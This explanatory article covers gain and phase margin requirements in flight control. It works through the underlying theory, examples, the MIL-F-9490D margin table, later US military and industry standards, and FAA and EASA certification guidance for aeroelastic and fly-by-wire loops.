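# Gain and phase margin requirements in flight control specifications

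## What gain and phase margins measure

Gain margin and phase margin measure how far a feedback system is from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the feedback can change before the system starts to oscillate or diverge. The phase margin is how far the timing of the feedback can shift, expressed as an angle, before the same thing happens. Designers of aircraft flight controls have worked to required minimum values for half a century. The most familiar values, 6 decibels and 45 degrees, appear in the US military specification MIL-F-9490D of 1975.

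Gain and phase margin requirements specify numerically how robust a flight control system must be. The real aircraft will differ from the designer's model of it, so the designer must show that the control system would remain stable if the difference were as large as the specified amount. Whether a rule of the same form could work for artificial intelligence depends on what the numbers mean in flight control and what supports them.

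### Why aircraft use feedback, and how delay spoils it

Feedback means measuring what a system does and using the measurement to correct it. In a typical pitch control loop, a gyroscope measures how fast the nose is rising or falling, a computer calculates a correction, and an actuator moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail. The air pushing on the elevator changes the nose's motion, and the gyroscope measures the new motion.

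Aircraft need feedback partly because gusts disturb them. Feedback also compensates for the effect of speed, since the same elevator movement has a much larger effect at high speed than at low speed. Some airframes are also unstable, so a small disturbance grows unless something keeps correcting it. The Wright brothers' Flyer was unstable, and its pilot had to make the corrections by hand.

Delay can make a correction amplify the motion it is meant to oppose. Suppose the nose is bobbing up and down once a second. An immediate elevator correction would oppose the motion, but one that acts half a second late arrives after the motion has reversed and pushes the nose in the direction it is already going. The next swing is larger, and so is the next correction, which is just as late. The oscillation grows even though no part of the loop has failed.

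Real delays are usually shorter than that, but a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a faster cycle. A delay of 0.1 seconds is a tenth of a one-second cycle and half of a 0.2-second cycle. So a loop with any delay has some frequency at which its corrections arrive half a cycle late and reinforce the motion. The aircraft can still be stable if the loop responds weakly enough at that frequency.

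### Frequency response and decibels

Gain and phase describe how each part of a control loop responds to a steady sine wave. If a sine wave is fed into a linear system (one in which doubling the input doubles the output), the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, which can differ from the input only in size and timing. The gain is the ratio of the output's size to the input's. The phase is the shift in time, measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. An output that is a quarter of a cycle late has a phase of −90 degrees, and one that is half a cycle late has a phase of −180 degrees. The gains and phases at every frequency make up the system's frequency response.

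Engineers usually state gain in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which a gain of g becomes 20·log₁₀(g). A gain of one is 0 dB, and a gain of ten is 20 dB. Doubling the gain adds 6.02 dB, usually rounded to 6, and halving it subtracts the same amount. The scale is convenient because the gains of components in a chain multiply, so their decibel values add.

If we cut the loop at one place and inject a sine wave on one side of the cut, the signal travels around the loop through the computer, actuator, airframe and sensor to the other side. The loop transfer function, written L, is the combined frequency response of everything on that path. By convention, L leaves out the sign reversal that makes the feedback corrective, which happens when the computer subtracts the measurement from the command.

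L has a gain and a phase at each frequency, so it can be drawn as a curve in a plane, where a point's distance from the origin is the gain and its angle is the phase. At the critical point, −1, the gain is exactly one and the phase is −180 degrees. A wave at a frequency where L equals −1 comes back the same size and half a cycle late, which inverts it. The subtraction inverts it again, so it matches the wave that went in. If the cut is closed, the wave will keep itself going with no input.

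### The stability condition

It is tempting to conclude that a loop must be unstable if any wave comes back in step with itself and larger than it went out. Harry Nyquist, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, showed that matters are less simple. Nyquist (1932), in *Regeneration Theory*, called a circuit stable if the response to a small, passing disturbance dies out, and derived a test for this from the curve of the loop's frequency response. In modern terms, and for a loop whose parts are all stable on their own, the test is that the curve must not go round −1. (Nyquist kept the sign reversal inside the loop response, so the critical point in the original paper is +1.)

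For doubtful cases, Nyquist gave a pencil-and-paper procedure. One end of a line stays fixed at the critical point while the other travels along the whole curve, including its mirror image for negative frequencies. If the line's net rotation is zero, the critical point is outside the curve and the loop is stable.

Bode (1940), in *Relations Between Attenuation and Phase in Feedback Amplifier Design*, noted that a telephone amplifier that only just passed such a test on paper could still break into "uncontrollable singing" once built, because small errors in design and construction could carry the curve past the limit. He therefore kept the curve away from the critical point by a gain margin and a phase margin chosen in advance.

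### The two margins

Raising the gain stretches the curve outward from the origin, and adding lag rotates it. Either change can push the curve onto −1. The gain margin measures how much stretching this takes, and the phase margin measures how much rotation.

*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines both margins exactly. The gain margins are two limits, one above one and one below, on a constant factor g that multiplies L. The closed loop is stable for every g between these limits and loses stability at either one. The upper limit is infinite if no increase in gain destabilizes the loop, and the lower limit is zero if no reduction does. The phase margin is the largest angle for which the loop is stable under every smaller phase shift.

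In simple cases both can be read straight off the frequency response:

- The gain margin comes from the frequency at which the phase of L reaches −180 degrees. If the gain there is 0.5, it can double before the curve hits −1, so the margin is a factor of 2, or 6 dB.
- The phase margin comes from the crossover frequency, at which the gain of L equals one. If the phase there is −135 degrees, another 45 degrees of lag would bring it to −180, so the margin is 45 degrees.

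Gain and phase margins are both relative to the nominal loop, the best estimate or measurement of the loop at the time. Gain margin measures a change in gain at fixed phase, and phase margin measures a change in phase at fixed gain, although a real aircraft can differ from its model in both at once.

### An example: an integrator with delay

Consider an autopilot that holds the wings level. To a first approximation, moving the ailerons (the surfaces near the wingtips) makes the aircraft roll at a steady rate, and the bank angle is the accumulated total of that rate over time. Engineers call such an element an integrator. Let the autopilot command a roll rate of K times the error in bank angle, and let everything that takes time in the loop add up to a single delay τ. The loop transfer function is then

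L(s) = K e^(−sτ) / s

The 1/s is the integrator and the exponential is the delay. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the response at a frequency of ω radians per second. The delay does not change a wave's amplitude, so the gain is K/ω. The integrator adds 90° of lag at every frequency and the delay adds ωτ radians, so the phase is −90° − ωτ × (180°/π).

The gain K/ω equals one when ω = K, so the crossover frequency is K itself. The phase at that frequency is −90° − Kτ × (180°/π), and the distance from there to −180° is

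phase margin = 90° − Kτ × (180°/π).

For the gain margin we need the frequency at which the phase reaches −180°. The integrator has already supplied half of that lag, and the delay must supply the other 90 degrees, or π/2 radians. That happens when ωτ = π/2, at ω = π/(2τ). The gain at this frequency is K/ω = 2Kτ/π. The margin is the factor that would bring it up to one:

gain margin = π / (2Kτ).

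If the delay τ is 0.1 seconds and K is 2.5π (about 7.85) radians per second, then Kτ is π/4, the phase margin is 45 degrees, and the gain margin is 2, or 6.02 dB.

If the ailerons were twice as effective as the designer believed, the gain margin would be gone and the aircraft would rock steadily from side to side at 2.5 cycles per second. Each cycle would last 0.4 seconds, with the delay accounting for a quarter of it and the integrator another quarter. Doubling the delay to 0.2 seconds would also leave no margin, but the rocking would be slower, at 1.25 cycles per second. Both formulas contain K and τ only as the product Kτ, so doubling either one has the same effect on the margins, as does raising both by 41 percent.

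The table keeps the delay at 0.1 seconds and varies K. Its last column is explained below.

| K (rad/s) | Phase margin | Gain margin | Time-delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.93 | 67.5° | 4 (12.0 dB) | 0.30 s |
| 5.24 | 60° | 3 (9.5 dB) | 0.20 s |
| 7.85 | 45° | 2 (6.0 dB) | 0.10 s |
| 10.47 | 30° | 1.5 (3.5 dB) | 0.05 s |
| 15.71 | 0° | 1 (0 dB) | 0 s |

A larger margin makes the autopilot respond more slowly. Without the delay, an error in bank angle would shrink by about 63 percent in 1/K seconds, or 0.13 seconds for the 45-degree design. Halving K doubles the gain margin, but the autopilot then takes roughly twice as long to level the wings.

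This loop gives 6 dB and 45 degrees together by coincidence. It helps show what those margins mean, but the figures did not historically come from it. Another loop, which Seiler and colleagues work through, is L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). It has an upper gain margin of 3.6, or about 11 dB, but a phase margin of only 29.1 degrees. The gain margin comes from the response at 3.16 radians per second and the phase margin from the response at 1.78. Specifications state both margins because a large value of one does not guarantee a large value of the other.

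### From degrees to seconds

Degrees are an awkward unit for somebody deciding whether a new flight computer is fast enough. The more direct quantity is the time-delay margin. In FBSwiki's *Frequency Domain Analysis*, a chapter summary from the online companion to a control textbook, it is the smallest time delay that makes the system unstable. For a loop with a single crossover frequency, the conversion is

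time-delay margin = phase margin in radians ÷ crossover frequency in radians per second.

In the autopilot example, 45 degrees is 0.785 radians, and dividing by 7.85 radians per second gives 0.1 seconds. This agrees with the earlier result that the loop already contains 0.1 seconds of delay and can take another 0.1 seconds.

The same phase margin allows very different amounts of added delay in different loops. A 45-degree margin allows 0.79 seconds at a crossover frequency of 1 radian per second, but only 0.039 seconds at 20 radians per second. A slow filter or a few extra computing steps could use up a good part of that 0.039 seconds, so a fast loop can meet a 45-degree requirement and still be quite sensitive to delay.

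Some loops have more than one crossover. For example, a strong vibration in the aircraft's structure can raise the gain of L back above one at a high frequency. The engineer must then convert phase margin to delay at each crossover and use the smallest result. Even with a 90-degree phase margin, a crossover at 60 radians per second tolerates only 0.026 seconds of added delay.

### Why an unstable airframe also needs a margin against lost gain

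In the autopilot example, only an increase in gain is dangerous. Reducing the gain makes the autopilot sluggish but does not make the aircraft oscillate. An unstable airframe, however, needs feedback to stay steady, so too little feedback is as bad as too much.

A small change to the example is enough to show this. Suppose that a deviation, left alone, grows at a rate of a times its own size. The loop transfer function becomes

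L(s) = K e^(−sτ) / (s − a).

Without the delay, the airframe increases the deviation at the rate a and the feedback reduces it at the rate K, so the deviation shrinks only if K is larger than a. If a is 2 per second, an uncorrected deviation doubles about every 0.35 seconds, and with the 0.1-second delay the loop is stable only for K between 2 and about 14.5. With a at zero, as in the original autopilot, the loop is stable for any positive K up to 15.7.

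At K = 4, this aircraft has an upper gain margin of 3.6, about 11 dB. Its lower margin is a factor of 2, so losing 6 dB of gain leaves the aircraft on the edge of diverging. Raising K increases the lower margin and reduces the upper one. A designer can have at most about 8.6 dB in both directions at once, at K = 5.4, and a more unstable airframe or a longer delay would reduce that maximum.

When the airframe has one unstable pole, the closed loop is stable only if the Nyquist curve of L encircles the critical point, −1, exactly once anticlockwise. Reducing the gain shrinks the curve toward the origin, and the loop becomes unstable once the curve no longer encloses −1.

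Gain can drop because control surfaces produce less force as the aircraft slows down, or because an actuator at its maximum speed moves the surface less than the computer commanded. Stable airframes can also have a lower gain limit. Nyquist had already described amplifier loops that are stable at low gain, unstable at higher gain, and stable again at still higher gain. A loop in that upper stable range can become unstable if its gain drops, even though every part of it is stable. Flight control specifications therefore put a plus-or-minus sign in front of the gain margin.

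## What the military specifications require

The U.S. Air Force's *Flight Control Systems* (1975), better known as MIL-F-9490D, covers the equipment that carries commands from a pilot or computer to the control surfaces of a piloted aircraft. Its margin requirement is in paragraph 3.1.3.6 and one table. Townsend and Raymond (1975), in *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-9490D*, reprint the requirement and discuss how to apply it. Both were engineers at Boeing, which helped the Air Force revise the specification.

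### The margin table

The table applies to feedback loops closed through the aircraft's aerodynamic response, such as the pitch loop described earlier. The contractor must show that each loop stays stable when its gain or phase changes by the stated amount, with the two varied separately.

| Mode frequency | Below minimum operational airspeed | Minimum to maximum operational airspeed | At limit airspeed | At 1.15 times limit airspeed |
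|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 Hz | 6 dB, no phase requirement | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | ±3 dB, ±20° | Stable at nominal gain and phase |
| 0.06 Hz to first aeroelastic mode | 6 dB, no phase requirement | ±6 dB, ±45° | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | Stable at nominal gain and phase |
| Above first aeroelastic mode | 6 dB, no phase requirement | ±8 dB, ±60° | ±6 dB, ±45° | Stable at nominal gain and phase |

The row that applies depends on the frequency of the mode, which is a natural motion of the aircraft with its control system switched on. Below 0.06 Hz, a cycle lasts more than 16 seconds, and a typical mode is a slow exchange of height and speed. The middle row covers the main pitching, rolling and yawing oscillations. The last row covers aeroelastic modes, which are vibrations of the flexible airframe coupled to the airflow. Large aircraft flex more slowly than small ones, so a 3 Hz oscillation could fall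 in the last row for a bomber but the middle row for a fighter.

The ±8 dB requirement covers gains from 0.4 to 2.5 times nominal, and the ±4.5 dB requirement covers 0.6 to 1.68 times nominal. The phase requirements for the fast modes are the largest in degrees but correspond to shorter delays. At 10 Hz, 60 degrees is a delay of a sixtieth of a second, while 45 degrees at 1 Hz is an eighth of a second.

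Townsend and Raymond attribute the smaller margins at limit airspeed to a willingness to accept less stability outside the normal operating range. At 15 percent above limit airspeed, the aircraft needs no margin and only has to be stable as modelled. The required margins are larger at high frequency because models are less accurate there.

### How to apply the numbers

All the margins in the table are measured from nominal values that the contractor supplies. The same 6 dB requirement therefore applies whether the contractor's model is excellent or crude. If the model is wrong, the error uses up part of the margin before the aircraft has flown.

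The specification uses "stable" more loosely than control theory does. Real actuators and linkages have slack and friction, and a loop that contains them can settle into a small oscillation that never grows. The contractor may accept such an oscillation, even with the gain or phase changed by the full required margin, as long as it stays within the limits for residual oscillations. The limits at every crew and passenger station are 0.04 g of vertical acceleration and 0.02 g of sideways acceleration, measured peak to peak. When the pilot needs precise control of attitude, roll and yaw oscillations may not exceed 0.6 degrees.

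The acceleration limits correspond roughly to what people can feel. Townsend and Raymond concede that little or no data supports the 0.6-degree limit, double that of the previous revision. They mention that crews of the AWACS radar aircraft had not complained about its roll oscillations of 0.7 degrees.

Some slow divergence is also acceptable, within the limits of the military's flying-qualities specifications. This allowance does not apply to autopilot loops, which must be stable with the margin applied at any amplitude above the residual-oscillation limits.

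The contractor changes one path at a time and holds the others at their nominal values. A path consists of the elements that connect one sensor to one producer of force or moment, such as an elevator. A pitch system that sends signals from a gyroscope and an accelerometer to the same elevator has two paths, and each needs its own margins. A single path can also contain several feedback loops. Townsend and Raymond give a block diagram with several loops but only one sensor and one moment producer, so only one stability requirement applies.

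Testing one path at a time misses errors that affect several paths at once. If the elevator is more powerful than predicted, the gain increases in both the gyroscope and accelerometer paths, and a system that passes each separate test might not tolerate the combined increase.

The margins must hold with the most adverse centre of gravity, mass distribution and external stores (weapons and fuel tanks hung under the aircraft). A rearward centre of gravity makes an aircraft less stable in pitch, and heavy stores can lower the frequency at which a wing vibrates. The requirement applies throughout the operational envelope, but contractors normally analyse and fly only selected points. Townsend and Raymond count the gaps between those points among the uncertainties that a margin must cover.

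At zero airspeed, every loop needs at least 6 dB of gain margin, including loops that do not depend on the air. During ground tests of a new autopilot on the B-52 bomber, one such loop made the control column oscillate at 4.2 Hz, and the motion grew until the autopilot disconnected. Engineers fixed the problem by changing a filter to reduce the gain near that frequency and by moving the sensor that measured the pilot's force on the column. After the laboratory tests that simulate wear, the zero-airspeed requirement falls to 4.5 dB, so a loop that started with exactly 6 dB would still pass if wear raised its gain by 19 percent.

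Any analysis a contractor offers as proof must include the major nonlinearities, which make a system respond differently to large and small signals. For example, an actuator's speed limit matters most in large, fast movements, while slack in a linkage matters most in small ones. Townsend and Raymond suggest analysing small movements separately from medium and large ones. They expect linear analysis to represent the flexible airframe better and simulation to handle the nonlinear effects better, so a contractor may want to use both.

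Under the military specifications, most contractors are expected to show compliance by analysis rather than by test. When engineers raise the gain on a real aircraft, they have to end the test once the first mode becomes unstable, and that mode is usually a slow one. They therefore can't observe the margin of a faster mode that needs more gain to become unstable.

### A compliance check on an invented fighter

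Suppose a fighter has one pitch path, from a gyroscope to the tailplane. The fighter has a slow mode at 0.02 Hz, a main pitching mode at about 2 Hz and a fuselage bending mode at 9 Hz, so all three rows of the table apply. Up to maximum operational airspeed, the computer adjusts its gain to keep the overall loop gain constant.

The slow mode depends on feedback for its stability. Analysis shows that it becomes unstable if the loop loses 5.2 dB of gain or the phase shifts by 35 degrees, but not if the gain increases. The requirement is ±4.5 dB and ±30 degrees, so the mode passes.

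Suppose the loop for the main pitching mode behaves like the integrator with delay from the earlier autopilot example, with K = 9.42 radians per second and a delay of 0.078 seconds. The formulas give a phase margin of 48 degrees and a gain margin of 6.6 dB, both above the required 45 degrees and 6 dB.

The bending mode fails the 8 dB gain margin requirement. Its loop gain peaks at 0.48 at 9 Hz, where in the worst case the signal comes back exactly inverted, and an increase of only 6.4 dB would bring that peak up to one. Phase is not a problem, because a signal that comes back smaller than it started cannot sustain itself at any phase. Townsend and Raymond recommend this use of low gain, called gain stabilization, for all the higher-frequency modes.

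The usual remedy is a notch filter, which weakens signals around a chosen frequency ω₀. A simple one is

N(s) = (s² + dω₀s + ω₀²) / (s² + ω₀s + ω₀²),

where d is the filter's gain at ω₀. Setting d to 0.5 at 9 Hz halves the peak and raises the bending margin to 12.4 dB. But a notch also delays signals at lower frequencies, and this one cuts the phase margin of the pitching mode to 44 degrees, just below the requirement. A shallower notch, with d = 0.8, leaves 8.3 dB for the bending mode and 46 degrees for the pitching mode, and both now pass.

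The designer then has to repeat the check with heavy stores. If the stores lower the bending frequency to 7 Hz and the peak stays the same size, the peak is no longer at the centre of the notch. The gain margin drops to 7.8 dB, and the design fails again. Moving the notch to 8 Hz gives a gain margin of 8.2 dB with or without the stores, and the phase margin of the pitching mode stays at 46 degrees.

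If limit airspeed is 10 percent higher than maximum operational airspeed and the computer makes no further adjustment, the loop gain rises by 21 percent, or 1.7 dB, because the force on the tailplane grows with the square of speed. The table gives the results for the final filter, assuming the slow mode's phase margin stays the same.

| Mode | Required, maximum operational airspeed | Found | Required, limit airspeed | Found |
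|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 0.02 Hz | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | 5.2 dB, 35° | ±3 dB, ±20° | 6.9 dB, 35° |
| Pitching, about 2 Hz | ±6 dB, ±45° | 6.5 dB, 46° | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | 4.8 dB, 37° |
| Bending, 7 to 9 Hz | ±8 dB, ±60° | 8.2 dB, any phase | ±6 dB, ±45° | 6.5 dB, any phase |

The slow mode becomes safer at limit airspeed because it is at risk when loop gain falls, and the gain is higher there. At 1.15 times limit airspeed, the loop gain is 4.1 dB above its operational value. That leaves the pitching mode about 2.4 dB from instability, which is enough because the specification requires only stability at that speed. The contractor would still have to show a 6 dB gain margin both on the ground and at airspeeds below the operational minimum.

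### Deriving margins from the expected errors

Under paragraph 3.1.3.6.2, a contractor can also propose its own margins if the procuring agency approves. The contractor estimates how far the gain and phase of aircraft in service could differ from the nominal values. The estimate has to cover poorly understood dynamics, manufacturing tolerances, ageing, wear, maintenance and minor material failures. The contractor chooses an acceptable probability that the real variation will exceed the estimate, with a lower probability for more critical functions. The margins must cover the resulting range.

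For example, suppose that three independent errors affect a loop's gain, with standard deviations of 8 percent for the tailplane's effectiveness, 4 percent for the actuator and 2 percent for the sensor. The combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 9.2 percent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only one aircraft in a thousand will exceed the nominal gain by more than 3.09 standard deviations, or 28 percent. The loop would then need a margin of 2.2 dB against increased gain.

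However, the specification sets a floor at 50 percent of the table's values. For the middle row in the operational speed range, the floor is 3 dB and 22.5 degrees, so the contractor in this example would have to provide 3 dB. With a probability of one in a million, the calculation gives a 44 percent increase, or 3.1 dB, which is above the floor. For aeroelastic modes in the same speed range, the floor is 4 dB and 30 degrees.

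The weak point of such a calculation is the list of errors. An effect that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, and few programs have enough data to know how often a one-in-a-million error occurs. Townsend and Raymond mention that most aircraft receive a series of minor modifications after entering service, which are particularly hard to predict at the design stage. Each has little effect on its own, but over several years they can change the stability margins significantly. A floor gives some protection against such omissions, although the specification does not derive the figure of 50 percent from any estimate of their size.

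Townsend and Raymond cite an earlier analysis that set margins in this way to allow for errors in structural frequencies. They think similar analyses could cover every frequency. The result would depend on how accurate the model was and how thoroughly the contractor planned to study wear and other departures from nominal.

### From Navy and Air Force documents to an industry standard

The Navy had its own specification for flight control systems, MIL-F-18372, which the Bureau of Aeronautics administered. For some classes of system, it required the contractor to build a working mock-up or simulator and check the system's stability under simulated flight conditions. The contractor had to submit the test procedure for approval beforehand, then compare the results with its earlier analysis, and later compare the flight tests with both. These clauses describe how to investigate stability but set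 no numerical margin.

GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, lists a March 1964 issue of the Air Force specification MIL-F-9490, which was revision C, and another document from March 1966. The Air Force and Boeing began work on revision D in early 1972. That April they met eleven companies, including Honeywell, Lockheed and Sikorsky, to hear what was wrong with the existing text. Government and industry reviewers commented on drafts in late 1973 and again in spring 1974.

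The margin table was probably new in revision D. Townsend and Raymond often compare a requirement with its predecessor in revision C, noting, for instance, that C required autopilots to cope with a gust of 40 feet per second and limited how fast and how far a failed system could move a control surface. But when they discuss the margins, they mention no earlier table and refer instead to values from previous successful aircraft programs.

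Revision D was current for almost 33 years, until the Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008), numbered MIL-DTL-9490E, replaced it on 22 April 2008. By then the Naval Air Systems Command was handling comments on the document. Revision E was approved for use across the department, but according to its cover, it was inactive for new design from the day of issue. Designers of new aircraft were to use an industry standard, AS94900.

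SAE International, an engineering society whose committees include manufacturers, suppliers and government agencies, published that standard, *Aerospace*, in 2007. It describes most of its contents as industry "best practice" with a record of success in production. To use other techniques, the contractor needs specific approval and must present evidence before committing to the design. A newer edition has replaced the 2007 text.

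The industry standard that followed the military specifications, SAE International's AS94900, still includes a margin table. It is the second of seven tables and is titled "Gain and phase margin requirements". For a new aircraft, the contract and the aircraft's flight control specification set the detailed requirements, so the buyer and contractor can still agree on different values.

### Margins and airworthiness decisions

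A specification defines what a contractor must deliver. The armed services decide separately whether an aircraft is safe to fly, using another document, MIL-HDBK-516.

The 2008 version of the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* is a handbook for guidance only. Contractors do not have to comply with it, even if a contract cites it as a requirement. It describes its criteria as qualitative and leaves the office responsible for each aircraft to define words such as "acceptable". One criterion directly addresses robustness by requiring engineers to verify that studies of uncertainty in the aerodynamic and air data reveal no unsafe handling in critical phases of flight. It does not state how much uncertainty the studies should include.

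The office turns these criteria into a certification basis, the list of what a particular aircraft must satisfy. It may set aside a criterion that does not apply if it gives a written reason, but it may not delete or weaken one that does. It should add measurable values where they are useful, which could include a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45 degrees. For more specific guidance, the handbook refers to civil regulations and the joint service specification guides, including one on vehicle control systems.

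Revision C followed in December 2014, and a Department of Defense directive cites it. The European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) records that every criterion was revised to match Revision C.

Revision D of MIL-HDBK-516 appeared on 29 May 2026, after three years of work by government and industry. According to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026), each criterion now consists of a standard and a method of compliance. The previous version also had a separate criterion statement. The method of compliance distinguishes the checks engineers must complete before flight testing from those that can come later.

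## How margins enter civil certification

Civil certification rules and guidance for airliners give numerical gain and phase margins only for the interaction between the control system and the flexible structure. These margins, 6 dB and 60 degrees, appear in non-binding guidance. Neither the rules on flight controls and stability augmentation nor their guidance gives numerical margins for the loops that stabilize the aircraft's rigid-body pitch, roll and yaw.

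Before an airliner can enter service, an authority has to approve its design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves designs under Part 25 of its regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a parallel code, CS-25, with the same paragraph numbers. Both agencies also publish guidance on acceptable ways to comply, and manufacturers may propose others. If a design has a feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA can write a special condition, which is binding for that aircraft type.

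### The aeroelastic rule: speed and damping

Section 25.629, *Aeroelastic stability requirements*, covers flutter, in which a flexing structure draws energy from the airflow and vibrates harder and harder. The aircraft must be free of flutter up to 15 percent beyond the design dive speed, the highest speed for which engineers design the structure. Up to the dive speed, "a proper margin of stability must exist" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), with no large and rapid loss of stability as the aircraft approaches that speed. The rule sets no numerical value for this margin. It also leaves the method open, listing analyses, wind tunnel tests, ground vibration tests, flight tests and anything else the FAA finds necessary.

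The 15 percent speed requirement constrains the design. Aerodynamic force grows with the square of speed, so 15 percent more speed means 32 percent more force, or 2.4 dB of extra loop gain if the flight computer does not adjust for it. Higher speed also changes the frequency and damping of each vibration, which a change in gain alone does not capture.

Speed margins are much older than electronic flight controls. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), the advisory circular on 25.629, traces the rule to 1931, when the rule said only that "no surface shall show any signs of flutter or appreciable vibration". In the mid-1940s, regulators added a factor of 1.2 on airspeed, based on research by the Army Air Corps. A later version, which the FAA (2022) quotes, accepted a margin of less than 20 percent if the aircraft was unlikely to reach such a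 speed and had "a proper margin of damping" at the dive speed. Europe reduced its factor from 1.2 to 1.15 in 2005, according to *Aeroelastic certification with EASA*, a 2026 presentation by Garcia, one of the agency's structures experts.

In its *Special Conditions* (1988) for the Airbus A320, the FAA justified a 15 percent margin by arguing that nobody could establish flutter speeds more accurately than that for an aircraft with a failure. The margin allowed for error in the prediction, much as a gain margin does, and was not directly related to the probability of the aircraft flying 15 percent too fast.

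The advisory circular is more specific about damping than the rule is. Engineers first calculate how the damping of each vibration changes with airspeed, leaving out the damping that the structure itself provides. They then assume that the structure provides 1.5 percent of critical damping, enough to reduce the amplitude of a free vibration by about 9 percent each cycle. Critical damping is the amount that would stop a vibration without any overshoot. Every significant vibration should be stable without the assumed structural damping up to the dive speed, and with it up to 1.15 times the dive speed.

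These values apply to calculations. By design, the circular sets no minimum for damping measured in flight. The manufacturer must still run flutter tests in flight up to the highest demonstrated dive speed, shaking the aircraft at each speed step and checking whether the damping is falling.

### The 6 dB and 60 degree values

A control system can cause a similar instability if its sensors pick up the structure bending and its computer moves a control surface in response. Here the FAA circular recommends "a gain margin of at least 6 dB" and, separately, "a phase margin of at least ±60°". The manufacturer checks both margins by analysis, one feedback loop at a time, for the structural modes of an aircraft in nominal condition.

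The full margins apply up to the dive speed and can then fall linearly to zero at the edge of the 15 percent envelope. If the dive speed is 400 knots, the recommended margins are 3 dB and ±30 degrees at 430 knots, and at 460 knots the aircraft only has to be stable at its nominal gain and phase. For a control law that operates over a limited speed range, its own design speed can replace the dive speed.

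The circular is not legally binding, and the word "must" in it applies only to manufacturers who have chosen its method. Those who prefer other margins should give a technical justification. A 5 dB margin is therefore not automatically illegal, but the manufacturer would have to persuade the FAA that it is proper.

The civil guidance starts with a gain margin of 6 dB for these modes, compared with 8 dB in the military table, but keeps the full 60 degrees of phase margin up to the dive speed. Both require only stability at 15 percent above the top speed. The circular does not derive its gain or phase margin values.

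If a failure would significantly change the gain or phase, the manufacturer should show that the aircraft stays stable, but the circular does not ask for margins of 6 dB and 60 degrees in that case. Manufacturers can leave out failures that they show to be extremely improbable, which means less than one in a billion per flight hour. They have to consider some combinations of failures, such as the loss of two hydraulic systems, whatever the calculated probability.

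In Europe the same values seem to carry more weight. Garcia describes CS 25.629 as harmonised with the US rule, and lists margins of ±60 degrees and 6 dB as "required" through a Certification Review Item. EASA and a manufacturer use this document to settle a particular issue during the approval of one aircraft. It can contain a binding special condition or only an agreed method, so "required" may be a little strong. Either way, the manufacturer receives the values through the individual project.

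### Control loops for the aircraft as a whole

In the fly-by-wire A320, computers move most of the main control surfaces by sending electronic signals to their actuators. The FAA's special conditions required Airbus to show either that nothing could unintentionally alter these signals or that the altered signals would leave "stable gain and phase margins" in every loop closed through the aircraft's aerodynamic response. The conditions defined both margins much as the military specification did, including the allowance for small residual oscillations. They set no minimum for either, so a gain margin of 1 dB would have satisfied a literal reading.

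One commenter wanted to replace the phrase with "no residual oscillations exist". The FAA refused, saying that wear and loose tolerances can cause small oscillations in a stable system. It kept the margins to ensure that someone had investigated the chosen loop gains throughout the flight envelope. The clause required Airbus to do a stability analysis but did not specify the result.

Current guidance on flight control systems still uses much the same wording. The FAA's *AC 25.671-1* and the guidance in EASA's *CS 25.671 General* (2020) both call for "stable gain and phase margins" when something corrupts a fly-by-wire signal. Possible causes include lightning, sensor noise, lost data and transmission delays. Both texts exclude the pilot's inputs, so they do not cover oscillations sustained by the pilot's own corrections.

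A condition that was once binding for the A320 is now general guidance. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised 25.629 and 25.671, the older regulations did not adequately address new flight control technology, and the agency had been issuing special conditions to cover it. The revision did not add a numerical margin to the guidance for these loops.

Section 25.672 covers stability augmentation, the use of feedback to make an aircraft steadier than its airframe alone would be. The EASA version requires the aircraft to remain safely controllable after any single failure of such a system, at any approved speed and altitude. Pilots must also get a clear warning of any failure that could endanger them if they did not know about it. A gain margin protects against differences between a working loop and its model. Because 25.672 addresses failures instead, an aircraft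 could satisfy it and still have a very thin margin when everything is working.

For the A320, the FAA replaced part of 25.672 with a broader requirement that the aircraft have suitable handling qualities after any combination of failures that was not extremely improbable. Test pilots rated its handling as satisfactory, adequate or controllable, the first time the FAA had used a systematic rating scale for control system failures.

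Current guidance also sets specific manoeuvres. After a failure, the FAA expects the aircraft to be able to:

- hold a 30-degree banked turn in either direction, and roll from one such turn to the opposite one within 11 seconds
- push over to 0.8 g and pull up to 1.3 g
- flare for landing in a 10-knot crosswind and stay on the runway until it stops.

Service records support some of the numbers used for failures. EASA estimates that control surfaces jam between once per million and once per ten million flight hours. It uses that rate to justify testing jams at any position that a surface would normally reach in 1,000 random flights. The phrase "stable gain and phase margins" gives no number, and nothing comparable supports it.

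When every system is working, much of the evidence comes from test pilots. The FAA's *Control Systems—General*, a 2022 draft of the current guidance, says flight tests are the typical way to check for over-control and pilot-induced oscillation. But test pilots can fly only some of the conditions an aircraft will meet, and a fly-by-wire computer may behave quite differently in the others.

In its guidance, EASA considers the usual handling tests insufficient for fly-by-wire aircraft and asks manufacturers to identify the features of their control laws that need special testing. Examples are abrupt changes in the control law, switches between modes, and robustness to pilots' manoeuvres and bad weather. The manufacturer then has to justify a plan of flight tests, simulator tests and analysis, and whether the plan is adequate is a matter of "engineering judgement". This is the closest the civil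 guidance comes to a general robustness requirement for these control loops.

### The Boeing 747-8

During flight tests of the Boeing 747-8F freighter, engineers found a vibration that never completely died out after a disturbance. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2011) attributes it to an unstable aeroelastic mode. Nonlinear effects stopped the vibration from growing without limit, so it settled into a limit cycle, an oscillation of steady amplitude.

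Boeing proposed a new function for the flight control system, the Outboard Aileron Modal Suppression system, which would move the outboard ailerons to reduce the vibration but not eliminate it. This did not meet § 25.629, which requires freedom from any aeroelastic instability. The FAA considered the vibration an instability even though it did not grow, and the rule had no provision for a system that controlled flutter without fully suppressing it.

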